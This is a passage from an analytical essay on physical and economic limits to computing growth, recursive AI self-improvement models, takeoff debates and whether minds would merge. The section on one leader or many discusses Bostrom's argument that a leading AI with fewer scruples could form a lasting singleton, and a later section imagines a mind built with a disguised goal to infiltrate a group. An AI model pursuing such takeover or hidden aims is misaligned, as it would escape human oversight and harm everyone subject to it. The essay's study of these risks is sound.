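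The loss of speed is a larger drawback. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg assumes that cutting heat by a factor of 1,000 means slowing the machine to about 3 percent of its original speed. Slowing down is still worthwhile for anyone with plenty of hardware, because a thousand slow machines would give off as much heat as one fast machine and do 30 times as much work.

Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, worked out how this trade-off affects very large computers. Power must enter and heat must leave through the surface, so the total speed of an ordinary computer grows only with its surface area A, however much hardware is inside. The total speed of a reversible computer with volume V can grow with √(AV). A spherical computer made 100 times wider has a million times the volume. It computes 10,000 times as fast if it is ordinary and 100,000 times as fast if it is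 reversible.

As such a machine grows, communication between its parts slows down more than computation does. In Earley's model, each part moves forwards and backwards through its computation almost at random, with a slight bias toward going forwards. Two parts that need to exchange data must reach the same point at the same moment. If one arrives early, it usually drifts away again, because staying in place would use energy, which is very scarce deep inside the machine. If the bias is b, each part computes at a rate proportional to b, but pairs of parts communicate at a rate proportional to b². The bias shrinks as the machine grows, so in the computer that is 100 times wider, each part computes 10 times more slowly and exchanges between parts are 100 times slower.

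Earley suggests letting only a few parts communicate at a time, so that each gets a larger share of the energy. That would restore their speed, but the rest would have to wait. For very large machines, the design that gets the most computing out of a given volume is therefore poor at linking everything closely. This means saturation and merger conflict even without any resistance to merging.

### Heat on the Earth

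Heat becomes a problem on the Earth long before matter runs out. The planet absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. Computers running on nuclear power, or on energy beamed down from orbit, would add to the heat that has to leave. Suppose they added 1 percent, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts. Radiation grows with the fourth power of temperature, so the planet would have to warm by about a quarter of a percent to get rid of it. Seen from space, the Earth radiates at an average of about 255 K, which makes the warming

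255 × 0.01 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.6 K.

This figure leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, which would probably make the warming larger.

The world now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts for all purposes, and data centres take a small share of that. Energy use could therefore grow about sixtyfold before its heat reached the 1 percent mark, which would take roughly two centuries at 2 percent growth a year. If the added heat equalled all the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, the same formula for radiation gives a warming of about 48 K.

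Matter is not a constraint at this stage. The Earth has about 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ atoms, enough to store 10⁴⁸ bits at Moravec's figure of a hundred atoms per bit. A computer made from the whole planet, running on 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts and operating at the Landauer limit, would need about 100,000 years to erase each of its bits once.

There are ways around the heat limit. Computers powered by solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, though dark panels absorb more than pale sand does. Reversible machines would give off less heat for the same work. Machines that didn't care about living things could let the planet get much hotter. The limit that keeps the Earth livable therefore holds only if somebody enforces it, so it depends as much on the fourth assumption, that no rule, rival or choice stops growth, as on physics. Moving the computers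 into space would avoid heating the Earth.

### Beyond the solar system

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate the energy needed to start settling every galaxy that a probe could still reach. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does, including self-reproduction and intelligence, and that machines will be able to do any task that people can. Under these assumptions, the size of a project stops being a serious obstacle, because machines can build more machines.

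The energy comes from a swarm of mirrors around the Sun, made by taking Mercury apart. The project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. Machines use the power to mine Mercury and throw material into space, where it becomes more collectors, which send back more power. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes useful power and that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material. They also assume that half the planet is suitable for making collectors, and that turning material into a working collector takes five years. On these assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of its mass is removed in the last four.

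The swarm then powers launchers that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a *replicator*, a device that can build copies of itself and larger machinery from local material. The launchers stay behind, but each probe needs its own rocket to slow down when it arrives. The next table gives the choices and how long the swarm would have to run to launch all the probes.

| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies reached | Time the swarm must run |
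|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50 percent | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80 percent | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99 percent | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These times allow for spare probes, two per galaxy at the slower speeds and forty at the highest, where a tiny grain of dust could destroy a probe. The six hours in the title are for the fusion case, which needs the most energy of the three.

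The most doubtful number is the mass of the replicator, which Armstrong and Sandberg set at 30 grams including its AI. They compare it to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak tree. But an acorn lands in soil, with air and water around it, while a replicator might have to start on a bare asteroid after millions of years in the cold. They also give a cautious upper limit of 500 tonnes, based on a probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980. With replicators that heavy, the fusion launches would use 11,400 years of the swarm's output. That is still tiny compared with the age of the galaxy, so the argument holds even if the replicator's mass is more than ten million times the 30-gram estimate.

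The calculation supports the third assumption, that physics leaves room for growth, on the largest possible scale. It gives much less support to the idea of merger. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and very distant regions will eventually separate so fast that no signal can pass between them. Probes could settle billions of galaxies and their descendants could fill each one with computers, but most of these galaxies would end up permanently out of contact, so one mind could not span them.

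### How large a system can stay in step

Within a solar system or a planet, signals do get through, but their travel time matters. The *latency ratio* is the time a signal takes to cross a system divided by the time one of its parts takes to complete a processing step. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg puts the ratio for a human brain between 0.1 and 10, since signals take from a few milliseconds to 100 milliseconds to cross it and nerve cells fire at most about 100 times a second. For a microprocessor he gets about 0.3. In both systems, a signal from the far side reaches a part within about ten of that part's processing steps.

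The ratio leads directly to a limit on size. Let a round system have radius R and let each of its parts take t seconds per step. A signal at the speed of light c crosses the system in 2R/c seconds. If the parts are to stay in step, the crossing must take no longer than one step:

2R/c ≤ t, so R ≤ tc/2.

The sizes below are for one-way signals. If a part has to send a signal and get a reply within a single step, the limit is half as large.

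| Time per step | Largest radius | Comparable size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ s) | 0.15 micrometres | Smaller than most bacteria |
| 1 nanosecond (10⁻⁹ s) | 15 centimetres | A large melon |
| 10 milliseconds, about the fastest nerve cells | 1,500 kilometres | Slightly smaller than the Moon |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 kilometres | Slightly smaller than the Earth |
| 17 minutes | 150 million kilometres | The Earth's orbit |

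A planet-sized computer can therefore keep all its parts synchronized at only about 25 steps a second. A modern chip runs billions of steps a second, so a chip in such a computer would wait tens of millions of steps for a signal from the far side of the planet.

The delays that Moravec described for fast minds become extreme across a solar system. Light takes about 499 seconds to travel from the Sun to the Earth, a distance known as one astronomical unit. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, that wait would feel like

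499 × 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 16 years.

A question and its answer would take 32 years to exchange, so parts of the mind could develop different opinions in the meantime.

### Cooling and wiring a Jupiter brain

A *Jupiter brain* is a computer the size of a planet or larger. A solid one would start to crush itself under its own gravity before it reached the size of Jupiter. Sandberg estimates that a ball of diamond would reach this limit at a radius of about 9,800 kilometres, somewhat larger than the Earth's. A lighter structure could be larger, but its signals would have farther to travel.

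Heat limits the size even more. A ball that produces P watts in each cubic metre makes heat in proportion to its volume but loses it only through its surface. At temperature T, the two balance when

P × (4/3)πR³ = σT⁴ × 4πR², so R = 3σT⁴/P,

where σ is a constant that describes how strongly hot surfaces radiate. A human brain makes about 14,000 watts per cubic metre. A ball of hardware working at that intensity could have a radius of 2 kilometres at 3,600 K, roughly where molecular materials melt. At 1,000 K, which is still far too hot for today's electronics, the limit is only 12 metres. An Earth-sized ball could produce no more than about 5 watts per cubic metre even at the melting point.

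Pumping coolant through the machine helps remove heat, but the pipes take up room. In Sandberg's example of a ball one kilometre in radius, computing hardware running at full speed fills less than 1 percent of the volume and cooling takes the rest. At 3 percent of full speed, the hardware could fill about 86 percent.

Wiring takes up still more space in Zeus, Sandberg's 1999 design for a planet-sized computer. Zeus is a diamond ball with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. Its nodes are about 0.3 millimetres across, and each has 100 links. Only 1 percent of the links go to distant parts of the planet, but these need over 2,000 times as much room as the nodes. Sandberg puts all the nodes in a shell 1,350 metres thick around an interior packed with optical cable. Giving every node more long-distance links, as a closely merged mind might need, would make the shell even thinner.

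Zeus also has to be very cold, and most of its computing has to be reversible. It has nearly twice the mass of the Earth, but at 4 K it can radiate only about 10 billion watts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Signals between its distant nodes take tens of billions of computing steps to arrive. Sandberg later concluded that a planet-sized system would have to use reversible computing or consist mostly of passive storage.

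Running a machine more slowly helps with heat and delay together, but the result for unity is surprising. Take a passively cooled ball of fast hardware that can be 470 metres in radius before it overheats. Slowing it to 3 percent of full speed cuts the heat a thousandfold, so the ball can grow to 470 kilometres. Its steps now take about 32 times as long, which means that the largest region able to stay in step is also 32 times wider. But the whole ball is 1,000 times wider. The number of separate regions that fit inside it has grown by

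(1,000 ÷ 32)³ ≈ 32,000.

The slower machine has larger unified parts but is less unified as a whole. A builder could avoid this by slowing the machine without enlarging it, but that would leave most of the possible computing power unused. In the kind of competition that fills Moravec's cyberspace, such a builder would be at a disadvantage.

### Slow minds and layered minds

A large mind is possible within all these limits if it thinks slowly. Sandberg notes that the human mind acts as a whole over a few tenths of a second, and light travels about 30,000 kilometres in one tenth. A mind running at human speed could therefore spread around the entire Earth. One that filled the Earth's orbit would need 17 minutes for each step. If each step corresponded to one firing of a human nerve cell at its fastest rate, a thought that takes a person one second would take this mind about 28 hours. The Sun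 should last for billions of years, so such a mind might not need to think faster.

Dyson suggested in 1979 that life in a cooling universe could think an infinite number of thoughts with a finite supply of energy by thinking more and more slowly. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* reports that the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman later concluded that this endless slowing seems physically impossible. *Black Holes* (2011) adds that one version of the scheme fails if the universe keeps expanding faster and faster, though Dyson thought that analog computers might rescue the core idea. These objections apply only to thinking forever, so a slow mind could still exist for billions of years.

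Sandberg's second reply to the problem of delay is to build the mind in layers. Small regions work quickly and stay synchronized internally. They pass results to larger, slower regions, which pass theirs to a top level that might take minutes or hours for each step. The human brain does something like this. Its fast systems handle most of seeing and moving, slower ones occasionally correct them, and the person doesn't notice the delays. Sandberg conjectures that a mind could have many more layers and still be unified at the highest level.

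The conjecture is reasonable, but the same description fits a large company, where clerks settle thousands of matters a day and the board meets every few months. Layers explain how a system spread across a solar system could coordinate itself, but not whether it is a mind or a well-run organisation. Measuring signal speed can't settle that either, because the two may have exactly the same delays. What the layers send each other also matters. A top level that receives a brief summary every hour has far less information about its parts than one that receives their full memories, and Zeus shows how much of a planet the cables needed to send those memories might fill.

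Physics rules out a solar-system-sized mind that thinks in nanosecond steps and whose parts are as closely synchronized as a brain's. It allows the slow mind, the layered mind, and a swarm of fast minds that never join. Deciding whether a system is one mind or a society of minds requires a theory of what makes many parts one mind, and we can't derive that theory from the speed of light.

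## Growth models: would self-improving systems fill their surroundings?

The laws of physics allow far more computing than exists today, but that alone would not make computing grow. I. J. Good thought intelligence would drive the growth by itself. Once machines could design better machines, he concluded, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

Good's argument leaves out how long each design takes. Suppose a machine takes one year to design its successor, the successor takes three years to design the next machine, and that machine takes nine. Each machine improves on the last, as Good described, but progress keeps slowing. An explosion happens only if each improvement speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down.

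### A model with one number

Economists have a simple model of this contest, which Charles Jones published in 1995 for research in general. Progress rises with research effort and falls as ideas get harder to find. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much work. Let R be all the research on that software so far. In suitable units,

A = R^r,

where r is the number of times A doubles when R doubles once. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call r the "returns to R&D". If twice as much research makes the software twice as efficient, r is 1. If it makes the software four times as efficient, r is 2.

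Now let the software do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient amounts to twice as many researchers, so research goes twice as fast after each doubling of A. But the next doubling also takes more work, because R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2 this comes to 0.89, and doublings speed up. With r = 0.7 it comes to 1.35, and they slow down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

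| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.7 months | 12 months | 16.2 months |
| Third | 9.5 months | 12 months | 21.7 months |
| Tenth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 14.5 years |
| All ten together | 6.3 years | 10 years | 53 years |

If r stayed at 1.2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years. No real machine can do that, so r has to fall at some point as software approaches the best its chips allow, but we can't use the model to find that point.

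Progress can still be fast when r is below 1, as long as someone keeps adding chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the computing available for running AI grows about 2.5 times a year. If chips multiply at a rate h, the growth rate of software efficiency in the model settles at rh/(1 − r). With r = 0.7 and h = ln 2.5, that rate is about 2.1, which means efficiency grows more than eightfold every year. This growth would fade if the supply of new chips stopped.

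Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that AI is driving its own improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration, because the early speedup is small. In the table, with r = 1.2, the second doubling comes only about six weeks sooner than it would at a steady pace.

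### How strong the software loop is now

People still do much of AI research, so the model needs another step to fit the present. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

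Cunningham and colleagues estimate r from growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Models have gained about 6.5 points on it each time their training computation grew by a factor of e (about 2.7), and the estimate assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation. The middle number then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra point on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 percent.

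Engineers' productivity currently seems to rise about 9 percent with each point Claude's score gains. Engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen about 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any speed-up, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 percent per point.

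At 9 percent, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56. If the supply of people and chips stopped growing, each doubling of efficiency in the simple model would take about 35 percent longer than the last. This is almost the same slowdown as in the r = 0.7 column of the table.

This result depends on two equally uncertain figures, the 9 percent and r. The 9 percent is an average over 16 points, and AI probably helped researchers much more at the end of that period than at the start. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the figure would be about 17 percent, above the threshold. For r, Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for all methods together. With tenfold progress and research effort still tripling, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7 percent, so the loop would already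 sustain itself. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold lately, which would lower r.

Labs rely on AI more than they did a year ago. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog shows a researcher's median daily spending on coding agents rising from near zero in February to roughly $600 in late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the last steep climb began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending measures only what goes into research. The amount of code produced is a slightly better measure, though longer programs are not always better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between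 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

AI has also improved at judgement, which is harder to automate than typing. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. In Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman describes the present as "in the singularity". According to the same article, people still select research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

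Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose that training a model has two stages of 50 hours each, and AI learns to speed up only one of them. A tenfold speedup of that stage cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, but no further speedup can bring it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. If the robots can reach only the low branches, adding more of them soon stops helping. A better AI model might be like a taller robot, though, so continued progress depends on how fast the robots grow compared with how fast they strip the branches.

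Computing hardware is another possible bottleneck. Some algorithms help only in very large training runs, and progress since about 2019 seems to have come mostly from these. A lab with excellent algorithms and a fixed stock of chips might then hardly improve its models. But researchers may have looked for such algorithms because they expected to have more chips every year, and they might have found different ones if chips had been scarce.

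The model's main use is to identify the quantities that matter. Labs could measure some of them by randomly varying how much staff and computing power each team gets, then comparing the teams' progress. They can't measure r for researchers far cleverer than any person, because none exist. An estimate based on hiring more people of ordinary ability may be much too low if a superhuman researcher finds things that no number of ordinary ones would, or much too high if the problems left by then are extremely hard. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, two contributors to Cunningham's co-authored paper find none of the suggested bottlenecks overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

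### From software to factories

Even a very strong software loop satisfies only the first of the six assumptions, because a data centre with better software still occupies the same building and draws the same power.

Forethought divides the feedback into three loops. In the *software loop*, AI writes better AI software. In the *chip technology loop*, AI designs better chips, which factories must then make. In the *chip production loop*, AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the mines and power plants that supply them. Only the chip production loop uses more and more matter and energy, so saturation depends on it.

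80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes the commercial motive for making more AI chips. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run and does work worth $20, investors will want many more. Output of AI chips has been doubling roughly every year, so a world with enough chips to run 270 million AI workers could run 540 million a year later. But people still build today's chip factories, and the feedback loop will be complete only when machines can build them too.

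In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. A plausible reason is that copying doesn't get harder the way discovery does. A second steel mill makes as much steel as the first, while a lab makes no progress by discovering the same algorithm twice. If a set of machines can build a complete copy of itself in a year, two sets will take another year to become four. This is the steady growth in the middle column of the table, and it requires no new ideas. Any improvement in the machines then shortens the doubling time.

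*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates that an economy in which AI and robots do all the work could double roughly every year. Its author, the physicist Damon Binder, assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and that such an AI could also control robots. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium, for instance, gives the electricity, ore and machining that go into producing it. With robots in place of workers, the economy can make every input it needs, and Binder uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together.

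Today's economy grows far more slowly mainly because it can't manufacture workers. A second factory is of little use with nobody to staff it, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Owners would have a strong reason to reinvest, and output would double every 20 months even if they reinvested only half of it.

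Growth would be slower at first. There are few robots now, and the machine tools for making them are scarce, so Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity supply would double in about four years, then again in another two. His calculation also depends entirely on its assumption about AI. He writes that current systems are not close to the AI it requires, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

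### What could slow the factories down

Binder answers the usual objections with the same tables. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so ore could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, but at today's costs an economy powered by solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would double in closer to two years than one. Even with construction delays, the doubling time would be well under two years. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

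These replies work well for the first few doublings but get weaker with each further one, and the world's energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output. People mine roughly 23 million tonnes of copper a year, from known reserves of about a billion tonnes. After ten doublings, an economy that used copper in today's proportions would exhaust those reserves in about two weeks. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and the Earth's crust contains far more copper than the known reserves. But engineers would need new methods to use these alternatives, and the 2017 tables would no longer describe the economy.

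Waste heat would become a limit even sooner. If energy use doubled every year, it would grow sixtyfold in only six years instead of two centuries, bringing waste heat to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight. Solar power on the ground would delay the problem, but eventually the machines would have to overheat the planet, leave it or stop growing.

Expanding beyond Earth is harder than Binder's doubling time suggests, because his model describes an entire economy copying itself. *Toward deep automation* argues that machines making machines need not mean hordes of robots building more robots, and it criticises the idea that humanoids will simply replace people in factories. Production depends on a huge range of specialised equipment. On Earth, ships and trucks can deliver any of it, but settlers on an asteroid would have to bring a far simpler set of machines that could still build every machine in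 the set. Davidson and MacAskill expect industry to move from human workers directed by AI to self-copying machines, and finally to manufacturing with atomic precision. They also discuss a case for weekly doublings, but only Binder's yearly doubling assumes methods that already exist.

Demand might run out before materials do. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is only three or four doublings. Growth beyond that requires someone to want more machines for their own sake. Binder expects countries and companies to keep reinvesting so that they don't fall behind each other. He thinks regulation would fail for the same reason, because if one country bans the robots, another gets rich with them, and "someone would say yes". Local opposition stopped at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three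 months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but cancelling a building is much easier than persuading every country to give up an industry. Both of Binder's arguments assume that there are rivals, and a single actor in charge might not want more machines or might restrict them.

### One leader or many

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one project could pull ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected such a *local* takeoff, because an AI that improves its own design benefits from each insight immediately, without having to share it. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where a small change in the number of neutrons produced per fission determined whether the reaction died out or kept growing. On this view, a project might look ordinary until shortly before nobody could catch up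 with it.

Hanson expected a *widespread* takeoff, in which everyone who took part would speed up together. He thought the next economy might double in size in weeks or months. Farming and industry both made the world economy grow much faster, yet no single farm or factory took over the world. In his view, progress comes mostly from many small innovations that firms copy, buy and sell, so a project that tried to make everything itself would lose to projects that traded.

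Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether intelligence depends on a few deep insights or on a large stock of knowledge that takes time and many people to build. Developments since then fit Hanson's view better. Leading AI systems have needed vast amounts of data and equipment, and several companies have kept pace with one another. But Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about what happens after AI takes over its own improvement, which nobody has yet observed.

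If two projects follow the growth table, with one starting a year later and nothing leaking between them, the leader's advantage also depends on r. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, it is about six times as capable as the follower if r = 1.2. If r = 1, it is twice as capable, just as it was after its first year. If r = 0.7, its advantage has shrunk to about 4 percent. Because accelerating growth turns a modest lead into a large one, people who believe in a strong feedback loop also tend to expect a single winner. Theft or staff changing employers would narrow the gap in every case.

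Industry works in a similar way. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production. If a country with a fifth of world output began doubling its output every year, while the rest of the world grew at 3 percent and did not respond, it would outproduce all other countries combined in a little over two years.

Nick Bostrom argues that such a lead could produce a singleton. *Superintelligence* compares the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between competitors. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and gaps in other technological races have often been months or years. A takeoff lasting days would probably be over before the runner-up began, while one lasting decades would give many projects time to catch up. Bostrom adds that the leader would have to use its advantage to form a singleton. The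 United States did not try to rule the world while it had the only atomic bombs, but he thinks an AI might have fewer of the scruples, doubts and internal disputes that hold human governments back. Better surveillance and communication could then make its rule last.

### Who would stop expanding

Hanson's 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* gives a reason to doubt that a slow takeoff with many actors is the safer route to a modest future. He models colonists who spread from one source of resources to the next and choose how long to stay, how many ships to send on and how fast to send them. Because nothing travels faster than light, nobody can catch up with those who left first at the highest speeds. The colonists at the frontier therefore descend from whoever expanded fastest, regardless of what most people wanted.

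An invented example shows how strong this selection is. Suppose 999 of 1,000 colonies stop expanding for good, while the last launches ten ships every century, and each ship founds a colony that does the same. After five centuries, that colony and its descendants number well over 100,000, and the other 999 make up less than 1 percent of the total. This happens even if no one intends it, and a slow start only delays it.

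The argument assumes that colonies vary and pass on their habits. Machines might copy their goals so accurately that almost no variation is left for selection to act on, and settlers who all left under a strict treaty might still be keeping it a million years later. Expansion also may not lead to saturation. Competition at the frontier rewards speed, so the winners may spend their resources on fuel and ships instead of computers. In Hanson's model they leave large quiet regions with vast unused resources, which he offers as an explanation for the empty-looking sky. Saturation would require later arrivals who stay and build. Moravec's competing owners would do that, provided that computing is the most profitable use of what remains.

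A fast takeoff under a single actor removes the competitive pressure to expand, because a secure singleton can leave Jupiter alone without being overtaken by a rival. It might keep most of the solar system as a nature reserve, or run a small, cold computer and save its fuel for later. It might also fill the galaxy if it has a goal that more computing always serves a little better, such as creating as many happy minds as possible. Even a singleton that wanted nothing from distant stars might send machines there to prevent rivals from emerging. Those machines could do this with very little computing and leave nearly all of the matter untouched.

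## Arguments from incentives: would separate minds merge?

If many owners fill a world with computing, it will contain many separate minds that constantly have to deal with one another. They can trade, fight or keep their distance, as people and countries do. They might also be able to merge, which people have never managed. Whether they would merge depends on what each would gain and whether a looser arrangement would bring the same gain with fewer drawbacks.

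### Three ways to connect two minds

The most direct route to what Sotala and Valpola call coalescence is a cable between two living brains. Cutting the corpus callosum seems to leave two minds in one head, so they expect that a similar connection between two brains would produce one mind. If surgeons later removed the cable, there would probably be two minds again, and neither could access the other's memories. While connected, the pair would have a single focus of attention, so they could do only one job at a time instead of two.

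Sotala and Valpola therefore prefer to connect people through an *exocortex*, an artificial extension of the brain's outer layer. A person would use one for months or years while brain and device learned to interpret each other's signals, and would then connect it to someone else's. If all exocortices used a standard format, strangers could link up as easily as speakers of the same language can talk. The hardware could also keep several trains of thought from interfering with each other, so the linked people might go on thinking separately while sharing one store of memories.

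This plan assumes that most of the cortex handles every kind of information in roughly the same way. Experiments on young animals support this assumption. When surgeons rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes to the area that normally handles sound, that area learned to represent what the animals saw. Adult brains adapt much less. Sotala and Valpola note that an adult who loses the area responsible for colour vision may stop seeing colours, while a small child with the same damage most likely would not. An adult's brain might therefore never fully grow together with an exocortex.

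The last route begins with *uploads*, hypothetical human minds that run as software. If the brains of Albert and Bob run on one computer, a programmer can link one of Albert's neurons to one of Bob's as easily as link two of Albert's own. The programmer would still need to know which neurons to link, because the two brains store what they know in different patterns. Trial and error could reveal this if some uploads let others copy them, experiment on the copies and delete the failures. AI systems are already software, so they would need neither surgery nor scanning. Engineers already combine AI models by averaging their internal numbers, though this works best when the models began as copies of the same one.

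### What they would gain

Sotala and Valpola give the example of an economist whose mind merges with a physicist's. Some pattern in markets may resemble a pattern in physics, and only someone who knows both fields deeply would notice. Reading each other's papers doesn't help the two much, because neither knows which papers to read. A merged mind could notice the resemblance quickly.

Merging could also end free-riding. In a group of a thousand, a member who works an extra day gets about a thousandth of the benefit, so everyone is tempted to leave the work to others. Minds that fully share one set of wishes would not have this temptation, because each would care about the benefit to the whole group rather than only its own share.

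Trust would improve for a similar reason. Sotala and Valpola describe merger as a kind of alliance that neither side can betray, because the two no longer exist separately. A mind that wants to protect Finland's economy might join one that wants to protect Sweden's, since both aims are fairly easy to pursue at once. But if a Finnish and a Swedish company bid for the same contract, the merged mind would still need a way to choose between them.

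### Can knowledge travel without preferences?

The case for merger depends heavily on whether a mind can copy another's knowledge without also copying the values and goals attached to it, a question Sotala and Valpola leave open.

A mind can sometimes acquire another's knowledge without acquiring its values. A burglar can learn how locks work from a locksmith without becoming honest. Speech and writing make this easy because they carry little information at a time, so the listener or reader can decide what to do with each sentence. A direct link between minds would carry far more and leave less time to decide. Much of what experts know also depends partly on what they care about. An experienced nurse sees at a glance that a patient looks wrong because she wanted patients to live and so built up a habit of attention. A mind that copied this habit would at least keep noticing patients, whatever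 it wanted before.

The way brains store information makes clean copying even harder. In Sotala and Valpola's design for linked exocortices, all the trains of thought share the same connection strengths, and each changes them as it learns. If the same connections also hold preferences, one mind's learning will shift what the other wants. Some preferences may be safe from this. Hunger and fear depend heavily on regions beneath the cortex, which an exocortex alone would not replace. But a preference for one political doctrine over another presumably depends on a lot of cortex.

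This problem is worst for the economist. He benefits from parts of the physicist's knowledge that he could not have asked for, so nobody can select only the useful facts beforehand. This kind of benefit most needs a close link, and it is also the most likely to bring unwanted preferences with it.

Sharing knowledge would not clearly lead minds to merge, whether or not it also changed their goals. If their goals stay the same, minds can trade knowledge and remain rivals, like two firms that license each other's patents. If their goals do change, minds that keep exchanging knowledge may slowly come to want the same things and end up merged without having planned it. But a mind that cares about its goals and sees this coming has a good reason to stop the exchange. Designers of AI systems might avoid this problem by storing goals separately from knowledge, but nobody has shown that a highly capable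 mind can work that way.

### Reasons to refuse

Minds that seem to share an aim may find on closer study that their aims differ. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that join to promote communism and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. They might want to separate, and nobody knows whether minds could do that safely after a long merger.

Privacy is hard to negotiate because people keep other people's secrets as well as their own. A lawyer willing to expose her own memories would still betray her clients by merging with another mind. An enemy might also build a mind with a hidden flaw, such as a false belief or a disguised goal, and send it to join a rival group. Such a mind could do more damage through a closer link, so a careful group would check newcomers thoroughly.

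A mind that wants above all to remain itself could refuse to merge, or send a copy into the merger and stay outside. Governments might restrict merging so that workers do not have to merge to keep their jobs. Sotala and Valpola doubt that such laws would have much effect if the advantages of merging were great and violations were hard to detect.

### Selection for minds that don't mind

Even if most minds refused to merge, the few that agreed might come to outnumber the rest. An upload that earns enough can rent a computer and copy itself, and employers would pay to copy the best worker in a field. Sotala and Valpola point out that copies of an upload only 0.1 percent better than its nearest rival might fill every job in its profession. If willingness to merge raises earnings, minds indifferent to their own identity should multiply fastest.

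Small advantages compound quickly. If one mind in a thousand is willing at the start, and willing minds gain 1 percent on the rest with each round of copying, they make up half the population after about 700 rounds, since 1.01⁶⁹⁴ ≈ 1,000. At one round a week, that takes about 13 years.

By the same arithmetic, merged minds would dwindle just as fast if they were 1 percent *less* productive because they spend time settling conflicts among their wishes. The argument therefore depends on a comparison of productivity that nobody can make yet. It also depends on open competition, which a singleton or a sufficiently strong government could end.

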